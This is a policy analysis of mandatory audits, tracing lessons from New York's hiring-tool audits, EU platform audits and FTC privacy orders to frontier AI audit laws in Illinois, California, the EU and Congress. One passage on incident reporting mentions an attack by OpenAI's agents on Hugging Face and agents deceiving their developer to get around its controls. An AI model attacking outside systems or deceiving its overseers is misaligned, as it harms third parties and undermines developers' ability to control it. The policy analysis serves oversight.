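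When a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can hide a large disparity. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is a third of men's. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) counts this mismatch between the measure and the way employers use the tools among the main weaknesses of the New York audits.

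### Employers decide whether the law applies to them

The New York City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023, after writing the detailed rules. Under the final rules, a tool needs an audit only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use identical software but only one need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process.

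For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the last round of public comments on the rules. Companies that sell hiring software wanted narrower definitions and more exceptions. Civil-society groups warned that the test would let employers exempt themselves, but the department kept it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates in autumn 2023. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job applicant might, and found 18 reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

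These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may be hiding an audit. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many should, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One said that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. That may count as a success for the law, though nobody knows whether that employer's human recruiters are fairer.

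The published results also looked suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors had told Groves and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it, probably because a year of maximum daily fines comes to $547,500, while a discrimination lawsuit based on the employer's own published figures could cost far more. If hiding a bad result costs less than publishing it, a law can compel audits and still leave the public with a selected sample.

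### What the published audits measured

By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports after hundreds of hours of searching. They found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. In their larger collection, 53% of audits contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This could be consistent with nine in 386 ratios falling below 0.8, because each audit reports many ratios. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits with 30 ratios would contain at least one.

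Missing data was a larger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selected 50% of men and 40 of the 100 women whose sex was recorded, and that the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and the ratio of their rate to the men's would be 0.53. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the rate would be 60% and the ratio 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published ratios and found that 70% of them could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that this figure rests on an extreme assumption. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the applicants with missing data resembled the others.

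Some audits had more serious problems than incompleteness. The rules let auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and one auditor used randomly generated applicant scores. Another auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor reported a failure.

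One auditor told Groves and colleagues that auditors acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women. Auditors also had trouble getting records, because the law binds the employer while the software company often holds the data. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) point out that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

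### A regulator without the skills to check

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the bias audit had been an "undefined concept" when the law passed. She said that her department, which is responsible for enforcement, had no expertise in AI or discrimination, had been given no new resources for the job, and had received few complaints.

In December 2025 New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that helps explain the lack of complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations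 among the same companies.

Those 32 companies came from lists compiled by outside researchers, according to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The department was therefore checking employers that had already published something, while those that had published nothing faced little risk. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to set up a process for finding violators that nobody had complained about. It said that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Under this law, however, such evidence is unlikely to appear unless the department goes looking for it. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.)

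Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities.

The law created a market for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 firms, and some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said that the audits had made clients think about their use of AI for the first time. But interviewees disagreed about whether an independent auditor may also advise the client on fixing problems, and some employers had used another department of their own company as the "independent" auditor. Nearly every audit covered only sex and race, the legal minimum, and left out disability and age.

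Waiting longer would probably not have prevented the worst failures, which came mainly from drafting and enforcement. Employment lawyers had used the impact ratio for decades, so the city did not need a trial to develop it. Before the rules became final, commenters had also predicted what would happen if employers were given discretion. A pilot might have revealed how hard it was to get data from software companies. But the city had about 20 months between passage and enforcement and did not use them to train or fund its regulator, and the delay in a phased mandate can be wasted in the same way.

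### Yearly audits of Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of scope. The European Commission designates "very large" platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it is clear which companies must be audited. Under Article 37, each must pay an independent auditor at least once a year to assess its compliance with the Act, including on illegal content and risks to elections. Zornetta (2026) sees these audits as a response to platforms' own transparency reports, which critics had long dismissed as public relations.

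The Act requires platforms to give auditors access to their data and premises, and bars firms from auditing platforms to which they have recently sold related services. More detailed rules that the Commission adopted in October 2023 require auditors to use a standard template and reach a separate conclusion on each obligation (positive, positive with comments, or negative). If any conclusion is not positive, the auditor must recommend improvements, and the platform must adopt them or explain why it will not. The rules are less specific about methods. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) compare quantitative and qualitative methods that auditors might use to examine a platform's effects on elections, human rights or gender-based violence.

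Accounting and consulting firms took on much of this work, and the first reports, on 19 platforms and search engines, appeared at the end of 2024. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) notes that every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. The audits were therefore not a formality, at least on paper. But each report covers many obligations, so nearly all could contain a negative conclusion even though most conclusions were positive. KPMG (2026), which sells services in this market, compared the two rounds:

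| Auditors' conclusions | First round (2023/24) | Second round (2024/25) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so none of the percentages represents obligations on which the auditor declined to give an opinion. KPMG (2025) noted after the first round that auditors had declined in some cases, and its analysis of the second round found that the Commission's investigations still limited the overall conclusions. Auditors have reason to withhold an opinion on a matter under investigation, since the regulator may soon contradict them, but these are often the matters on which the public most needs an independent view. KPMG also reports that regulators are concentrating on the articles about systemic risk, the part of the Act that most resembles a frontier safety law. Without a count of refusals, the rise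 in positive conclusions is hard to interpret. If auditors gave no opinion on 20 of every 100 obligations, a 79% positive rate among the rest would mean that only about 63 of the 100 had received a positive conclusion.

The fall in negative conclusions may reflect platforms fixing their problems or auditors becoming more lenient. Re-measurement showed which was true for Gujarat's factories, but nobody appears to have re-checked a random sample of the European conclusions.

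A change of auditor at X, formerly Twitter, gives some reason to suspect ratings shopping. X hired FTI Consulting for its first audit, and FTI was more critical than other platforms' auditors, even on obligations that the Commission was investigating. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X then hired a different firm, BDO, instead of working to carry out FTI's recommendations. The switch does not prove that BDO was more lenient, but other auditors will have noticed that they can lose a client by writing a critical report. Compulsory publication stopped X from hiding FTI's report, but not from choosing another auditor the following year.

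KPMG found that the first round of reports had a generally consistent structure. The shared categories make it possible to compare one year with the next, but the substance is harder to compare. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) notes that some reports disclose compliance benchmarks that the platforms themselves had defined. Disclosure lets outsiders criticize weak benchmarks, but two platforms can still both receive a positive conclusion after meeting quite different standards. After the first round, Solarova and Pecher (2026) wrote that little was still known about how well the audits ensured compliance with the Act's rules on algorithms.

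Both mandates created work for auditors, but only Europe's also produced a standard report and almost complete participation within about two years. Europe's mandate has not yet produced a common measure of compliance, partly because the law was new and its broad duties had no settled meaning when the audits began. That uncertainty may shrink as the Commission decides more cases. The law's drafters also chose to let platforms select and pay their auditors, a problem that time alone will not correct.

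### Privacy assessments of Facebook

The FTC has ordered assessments for longer, since 2002, and weak practice in them has been slow to change. It usually orders them for 20 years at a time, as part of settlements with individual companies. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement required Facebook to set up a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years.

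Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy controls. In its report on the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that the controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. During those two years, Facebook learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The scandal broke in March 2018, and Facebook later estimated that it affected up to 87 million people.

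PwC assessed Facebook against the privacy programme that Facebook's own managers described, much as auditors in Illinois will assess each AI developer largely against its own safety framework. The 2012 order did not stop an assessor from relying on what managers said. An assessor could find every listed control operating and still miss a leak through outside apps if the controls did not adequately cover it.

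In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a stricter order. The assessor now has to gather its own facts, take samples and run tests, and may not rely primarily on managers' assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, which also reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors. These changes are roughly equivalent to moving from AAL-1 to AAL-2 on the scale of AI Assurance Levels.

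The FTC made similar changes to its data-security orders for other companies after an appeals court ruled in 2018 that one of its orders was too vague to enforce. Assessors must now identify the evidence for their conclusions and keep documents that the agency can demand.

The new terms seem to have led to more critical assessments. In 2023 the FTC accused Facebook of violating the new order and cited gaps and weaknesses that the independent assessor had found in its privacy programme. This is only one company, and the assessor had also changed, so the wording of the order may not fully explain the difference.

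Accounting firms already offered such assessments, so these orders did not need to create a profession. But the orders gave official standing to a weak form of assessment, and the FTC tightened the terms for Facebook only after 17 years and a scandal. Both drafting and enforcement were at fault, since the orders let an assessor accept too much from the company, and the FTC received the reports and could have questioned them. Because the FTC writes a new order for each settlement, it could raise its requirements without waiting for a legislature to amend a statute.

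### How an AI developer differs from an employer or a platform

All three mandates cover something easier to audit than the developer of a foundation model.

| | Hiring tool | Very large platform | Foundation model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Unknown | 19 in the first round | Perhaps a dozen |
| Main evidence | Records of who applied and who advanced | Company systems, policies and records | Model tests, security, internal use and release decisions |
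| Usual benchmark | Four-fifths rule, though not binding here | Legal duties, some with benchmarks set by the platform | Often the developer's own safety framework |
| Main harm | Frequent and countable | Frequent and partly visible to users | Possibly rare and catastrophic |

New York's worst problem should be the easiest to avoid when regulating frontier developers. These developers are few and well known, and a law can define them by computing power and revenue instead of by how they describe their own decisions. They also hold their own models and records, so an audit duty would fall on the companies that have the evidence. The problem would return if a law placed the duty on a hospital or bank that uses someone else's model.

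Audits of foundation models would be harder to check than New York's. The Comptroller's staff could find possible violations in New York partly because the audits consist of public tables. Anyone can see that a ratio above 1 is wrong when the formula divides by the highest rate, and more than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained such a ratio. The public summary of a foundation model audit might contain only the conclusion that a developer's safeguards against biological misuse were adequate. To notice a mistake, a regulator would need the auditor's confidential evidence and staff able to understand it.

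Foundation model developers probably share employers' reluctance to publish bad results. If an auditor reports a serious weakness, anyone who later sues the developer can use the report as evidence, and the developer may have far more to lose than a New York employer. A small daily fine for withholding the report would be unlikely to persuade it to publish.

Yearly audits also suit hiring tools and platforms better than they suit companies that release several models a year. X's second audit report (2025) covers August 2024 to June 2025 and became public in late November, five months later. A frontier developer could release a new model in that time, and an audit on the same timetable would then describe a system that many customers had already stopped using.

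## Laws that require, license or omit audits of foundation models

Illinois also requires yearly audits of frontier developers. Cooley notes that the two earlier state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not require audits. California passed two more laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors but do not require developers to be audited. The European Union relies on a voluntary code whose signatories agree to let outsiders test their models.

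| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers above a computing threshold with revenue over $500 million | Auditors that apply for designation as IVOs | Anyone who audits the controls a company needs to comply with state law | Developers of models with "systemic risk" that sign the Code |
| What is examined | Compliance with one section of the law, and internal controls | The risks of an AI system, if a client asks | Those controls, if a client asks | The model, for each systemic risk |
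| Criteria | The statute and the developer's own framework | Methods the IVO proposes | Industry standards, where they exist | Largely the developer's own risk thresholds |
| Who may audit | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | Designated IVOs | Registered auditors | Qualified outside evaluators |
| Who pays | The developer | The client, at market rates | The client | Not specified |
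| What is published | A summary and a redacted report | The state's criteria for IVOs, but no findings | The auditor's registration details, but no findings | A summary of the developer's own report, where needed to manage risk |
| Start date | 1 January 2028 | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 | Code published in July 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | Loss of designation | Removal from the register | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for breaching the Act |

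### What auditors in Illinois will check

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires audits of companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with low sales could therefore build an equally capable model without having to be audited.

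Skadden and Cooley both describe the audit as a check on compliance with the whole law. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is narrower. The auditor examines compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, under which a large developer must:

- publish a frontier AI framework on ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its protection of model weights and its own use of its models, and follow that framework
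- publish a transparency report with each new model, summarizing its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models in-house
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. An auditor would look at how the developer handles incidents, because the framework has to cover that, but need not check whether the developer reported them to the state on time. Another clause suggests that the drafters may have intended audits to cover reporting too. Illinois will let developers comply with an equivalent federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law requires audits of both incident reporting and risk assessment.

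On either reading, the auditor has to check whether the developer followed its own framework, not decide whether the model is safe. Suppose a developer's framework promises to hold back any model that helps novices complete more than 30% of the steps in a simulated weapons task. A new model helps them complete 25%, and the developer releases it. The auditor confirms that the test took place, that the company recorded the score honestly and that the right executive approved the release, so the developer has complied. The law leaves the choice of a sensible limit to the developer. If the score had been 35%, releasing the model would have broken the law even if the model was harmless in practice.

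The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. This assessment could be the most useful part of the audit report. An auditor who found that the safety team learned of releases only after they happened would have reason to report it, even if the developer had made no commitment on the subject in its framework.

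The law gives auditors access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has to publish. The developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may stop them from taking notes or making copies. The law does not mention running the model or interviewing staff. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but would have to persuade the developer, which is its client.

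### Who chooses the auditor and who reads the report

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result. These restrictions prevent the crudest kind of corruption but leave in place the pressure that made Gujarat's auditors lenient. Illinois does not limit how long a firm can audit the same developer or require anyone to re-check a sample of the work.

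The state does not license auditors either. A firm must show competence, which includes "experience employing or contracting with" people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could probably qualify by hiring such people as contractors. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI has no settled auditing standards yet, so the first auditors will largely decide what the phrase means.

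The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. The law sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well after January 2028.

Two clauses leave unclear how much of the report state officials may read. One gives them the report on request "with redactions", while the other exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public-records requests. If the first clause prevails, a developer could hide the same passages from the state as from the public. Nobody in Illinois has the task of telling the public how much the hidden passages matter, which METR did for Anthropic's sabotage report.

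Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimated that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped its first audit might be fined no more than the audit would have cost. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.005% of that revenue. Bad publicity may deter such a company more than the fine does.

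A bad report does not block a model's release, but it can have legal consequences, because a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. If the auditor reports a material deviation, the Attorney General has evidence to seek a penalty. Developers therefore have reason to argue that a deviation was immaterial, and to write frameworks that are hard to violate. Cooley advises clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege in the audit. Lawyers may therefore have considerable influence over what gets written down.

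### The Illinois clause is older than the practice it regulates

Much of the Illinois audit clause closely follows SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Both texts require developers to "annually retain" an outside auditor to check compliance with "this section", and both require a detailed assessment of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. SB 1047 contained these terms more than a year before METR first reviewed an Anthropic risk report. It would also have required a state agency to issue rules for auditors, which Illinois left out.

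Didech's earlier Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, had already proposed third-party audits of large frontier developers, and he became SB 315's chief sponsor in the House. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that SB 315 had been on file since January 2025 but received its first floor amendment on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later. Legislators had little time to gather evidence on how to audit a frontier developer, and little evidence existed. However, they had wording that other legislatures had already debated and, in SB 53, a working model for the disclosure duties.

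The law will produce more evidence than its drafters relied on. Published audit reports must describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information it reviewed, so outsiders will be able to compare audits. From January 2029, the state must also report every year on safety incidents and recommend any changes to the law.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. From then, every frontier developer must report incidents within 72 hours, including developers too small to need an audit. Illinois will therefore have a year of incident reports before the first audit begins, which could provide a useful baseline. King and Lenox used this kind of record to judge the chemical industry's safety programme.

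However, the definition of a reportable incident is narrow, so few may qualify. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts only if someone is killed or injured. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so it would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state's annual report will also combine the incidents and remove the companies' names, so readers could not tell whether developers with better audits had fewer incidents.

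Differences between state laws will not create a natural experiment. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, but the same few developers operate in all three states. A developer audited under the Illinois law also serves Californians, so there is no unaudited group to compare it with. The revenue threshold separates audited developers from exempt ones, but both groups will be too small for statistical comparison. Researchers will mostly have to compare the same companies before and after 2028, even though the models and other laws will also be changing.

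The delay before the mandate may lead to some voluntary audits. Skadden suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the law requires one, to find and fix problems early. That would be a sensible use of the time, but developers need not publish trial audits, so the legislature could learn nothing from them before 2028.

### California licenses auditors and leaves the audit optional

CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Both laws address the complaint that nobody is qualified to audit AI systems. SB 813 creates a mark of expertise that auditors can seek, while AB 1405 creates a register that they must join before doing certain work.

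Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants must show their qualifications and describe the tests and methods they would use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical skill, manages conflicts of interest and remains independent of its clients. The agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons such as misleading reports or poor cybersecurity. Clients may pay an IVO market rates if the payment does not depend on the result.

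The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit, and it gives developers less reason to volunteer than earlier drafts did. CalMatters has published several versions of the bill. In the first version to address AI, certification would have been a defence against a lawsuit over harm. In a later version, it would have created only a presumption that the developer took reasonable care. In the final law, an audit that follows an accepted standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This protects injured people if a certificate is mistaken, but it also removes the main reward for getting certified.

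The bill's sponsors also gave up most of the evidence the bill might have produced. An earlier version would have required each IVO to report annually on whether existing tests and safeguards were adequate for the risks it had observed. The final law requires a summary of the IVO's standards and methods, any changes in its governance or funding that bear on its independence, and any changes to its application. The report need not include audit findings or the number of audits carried out. The first report is due no sooner than a year after designation, so if the agency takes until its deadline, legislators will receive no IVO reports before 2029.

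The law's working groups may be more informative at first. The agency must bring together AI safety experts, engineers from competing AI companies and others to help identify standards, then report the groups' findings to the legislature. That would give California a record of where practitioners agree, although the engineers' employers may one day be the IVOs' clients.

AB 1405 is stricter. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. A covered audit is one that examines the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Because SB 53 requires developers to follow their own frameworks, an audit of whether a developer does so would probably be covered, even if it were voluntary. To register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its services, standards and procedures.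 The state does not test an auditor's competence before registering it, but can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the violation.

Some of those rules deal with familiar problems:

- An auditor may not evaluate a system or control that it helped to design for the client.
- A person who had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the client must wait 12 months before auditing it.
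- The report must identify anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess, and any important gaps in access or evidence.
- The auditor must keep the evidence for its results for at least ten years.

METR's investigation of OpenAI showed why it matters to disclose what an auditor did not examine. But under AB 1405 the report goes to the client, who does not have to publish it, so the public may never see this information. The legislature also weakened the bill's limits on auditors taking jobs with clients. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client until 12 months after the audit. The final law bars an individual from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while the audit is under way, so an auditor who hopes to join a frontier developer can apply as soon as the audit ends.

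Licensed accountants are exempt from the law's detailed rules on independence and reports if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This spares accounting firms from following two sets of rules, and their profession has more experience disciplining its members than AI auditing does. But PwC was an established accounting firm when it found Facebook's privacy controls adequate, so a professional licence does not guarantee that an auditor has examined the right things.

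Both laws now define an AI audit as a check of controls. In an earlier version of SB 813, a covered audit would have assessed whether an AI system met "minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" under state law. The final wording refers to "internal controls, processes, or systems" needed for compliance. Auditors already know how to check controls, and no American state has yet set a minimum safety standard that frontier models must meet. But as in Illinois, a passed audit will be evidence about how a company is run and only indirectly about its models.

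Virginia's HB 797 calls only for a study of independent verification, not a scheme to carry it out. A study can compare possible schemes and collect testimony, but it cannot show what an auditor would find inside a company that has not agreed to an audit.

### Why audit clauses disappeared from SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Earlier versions of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also required audits. A summer 2025 version of SB 53 would have required yearly audits of large developers from 2030, but the legislature passed the bill that September without the clause. New York's legislature removed a similar clause before passing the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law but did not restore the audit requirement.

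Neither law gives a reason, so any explanation has to be inferred from the circumstances, the most obvious of which are political. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which technology companies had campaigned against, a year before SB 53 reached him. Senator Scott Wiener, who sponsored SB 53, had also written SB 1047 and needed a bill that Newsom would sign. Disclosure was easier for companies to accept because the largest ones were already publishing safety frameworks. This fits CSIS's finding that state bills close to industry practice tended to pass.

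The shortage of auditors was a more principled argument for removing the clause. California was considering rules for auditors at the same time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), an analysis of an early version of the registration bill for a hearing on 1 July 2025, describes the bill as setting minimum standards for AI audits under any state statute. California could have passed the duty and the standards together, but it passed neither in 2025 and only the standards in 2026, as one would expect if legislators thought that auditors should come first. But a delayed start would also have dealt with the shortage, and the SB 53 clause already included a delay of more than four years. The shortage seems more likely to have made the clause easier to give up than to have been the main reason for removing it.

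Both laws still produce some evidence about voluntary audits. Under SB 53, a large developer that releases a new frontier model must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing the model's catastrophic risks. Researchers can therefore count such evaluations more reliably than when developers could leave this out, but they still cannot tell how good the evaluations were. California's first yearly summary of safety incidents is due in January 2027, two years before Illinois's.

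### Europe's code has two ways out

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold, and sets no minimum revenue for the developer. Developers of these models must evaluate them, but the Act does not require them to use outside evaluators.

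The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with input from developers and civil society, adds that obligation for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the Code can rely on it to show that it complies with the Act, while others must show compliance another way. Meta refused to sign when the Code came out in July 2025.

Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The evaluators must have expertise in that risk, adequate information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. There are two exceptions:

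1. The model is as safe as, or safer than, another model that has already been through the full process.
2. The developer could not find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The first exception saves work when a developer releases a slightly modified model, but it relies on the developer's own judgement that the new model is no more dangerous, which an outside evaluator might dispute. The second excuses a developer that cannot find an evaluator. Developers have some influence over whether it applies, because evaluators may turn down work that gives them little time or heavily restricts what they can publish. In Illinois, by contrast, a developer that cannot find an auditor has broken the law.

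A developer that uses either exception has to justify it in a report to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission could show whether evaluators are too scarce by counting these justifications and publishing the totals. At present the public sees at most a summary of each report, and only where publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

After a model's release, signatories to the Code must give suitable outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and publish what they find. AB 1405 and the Illinois law lack such terms. However, the Code's evaluators do not check whether the company follows its own procedures, as an Illinois auditor must. The Illinois auditor, in turn, need not test models.

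Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can obtain access to the model through a technical interface or to its source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is $600 million, or 600 times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

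The European Commission can have an expert of its own choosing examine an unwilling developer, which no American state can yet do. But it uses these powers case by case, either to check compliance when it lacks enough information or to investigate a systemic risk. The examinations could therefore produce unusually good evidence about a few models but none about the rest.

A few other countries require outside checks on AI, usually for particular uses. Cooley describes a Vietnamese law that requires high-risk AI systems to undergo audits and independent testing before deployment and after significant changes. That requirement depends on the system's risk category, whereas the Illinois one depends on the developer's size and the computing power used for its models.

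### What Congress is considering

Congress has passed no law requiring audits of foundation models. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft dated 2 June, would require them twice a year. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes a separate House bill, H.R. 9925, as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for frontier AI. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

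More frequent audits would shorten the time a new model goes unexamined. If developers release models evenly through the year, a new model waits an average of six months for a yearly audit and three months for a twice-yearly one. The Massachusetts bill, which would require evaluation every four months, would reduce the average wait to two months. A dangerous model could spread within a few weeks, which is shorter than any of these waits, so audits on a fixed timetable are better for checking a company's practices than a particular release.

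By early December there were three more ambitious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who examines the models | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Revised version from Rep. Lori Trahan | IVOs | No binding federal safety standards |
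| MONITOR Act | New bill from Sen. Adam Schiff | IVOs | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with backers from both parties | Government evaluators inside companies | Government-set safety standards |

The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, so the proposal is only weeks old. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

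Two of these proposals depend on IVOs. California has created a legal process for designating them but does not have to set its criteria until 2028, and there is no record yet of how designated IVOs perform. This lack of evidence matters most for the MONITOR Act, because a mistaken assessment under it could put a dangerous model on the market with federal approval or keep a safe one off it. An IVO would also have to assess the model without any evidence from public use.

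Under the SAFE AI Act, government staff would test models before companies used or released them, so developers would not choose their own auditors. The regulator would learn from these tests directly instead of from redacted reports, but it would have to recruit scarce experts whom developers also want to hire. Most of the bill's measures would start after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call its biggest problem. Illinois allowed almost the same delay between the governor's signature and the first audits.

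None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so Illinois could keep its audits. Illinois treats a federal law as equivalent only if it requires "independent third-party audits". The state law does not define a third party, so it is less clear whether government evaluators would qualify.

The White House accord is the main federal arrangement for now. According to Stan, its six signatories gave themselves until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place. The first auditors may therefore start work before there are standards to audit against. An auditor with enough independence could use that month to criticize the draft standards.

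In December 2026 California lawmakers proposed the Assure Act, a bill that would go beyond all the state's existing laws. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that it would station independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models. A resident auditor could hear about an incident while the company was still working out what had happened, rather than at the next yearly visit. But people who share an office for years tend to come to see things the same way. Gujarat let no firm audit the same factory for more than three years running, and auditors who worked inside one company every day would need such a limit even more.

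## Designs for turning voluntary audits into statutory requirements

Legislators have so far written audit clauses mainly by copying earlier bills. They could also start from what auditors have learned in practice. For example, METR used messages from the agents' board to check whether OpenAI's records were complete. This check was simple and could have exposed a serious omission, but the Illinois audit clause does not specifically require one like it.

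### From a finding to a rule

Turning that check into a legal requirement would take about seven steps:

| Step | What happens to the completeness check | Who could do it | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common form | Every report gives the list the auditor checked against, the sample size and the share of records missing | The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of assessors | Reports omit what the auditor could not see |
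| Deposit | The auditor files the full report | A state agency, or a national institute such as CAISI | Contracts keep reports confidential |
| Comparison | Analysts count how often the check exposed missing records | The same institute, or vetted academics | Audits differ too much to compare |
| Draft standard | Experts write a minimum version of the check | NIST and international standards bodies | The audited firms write the criteria |
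| Trial | Several auditors apply the draft at several developers | The institute that holds the reports | Only willing developers take part |
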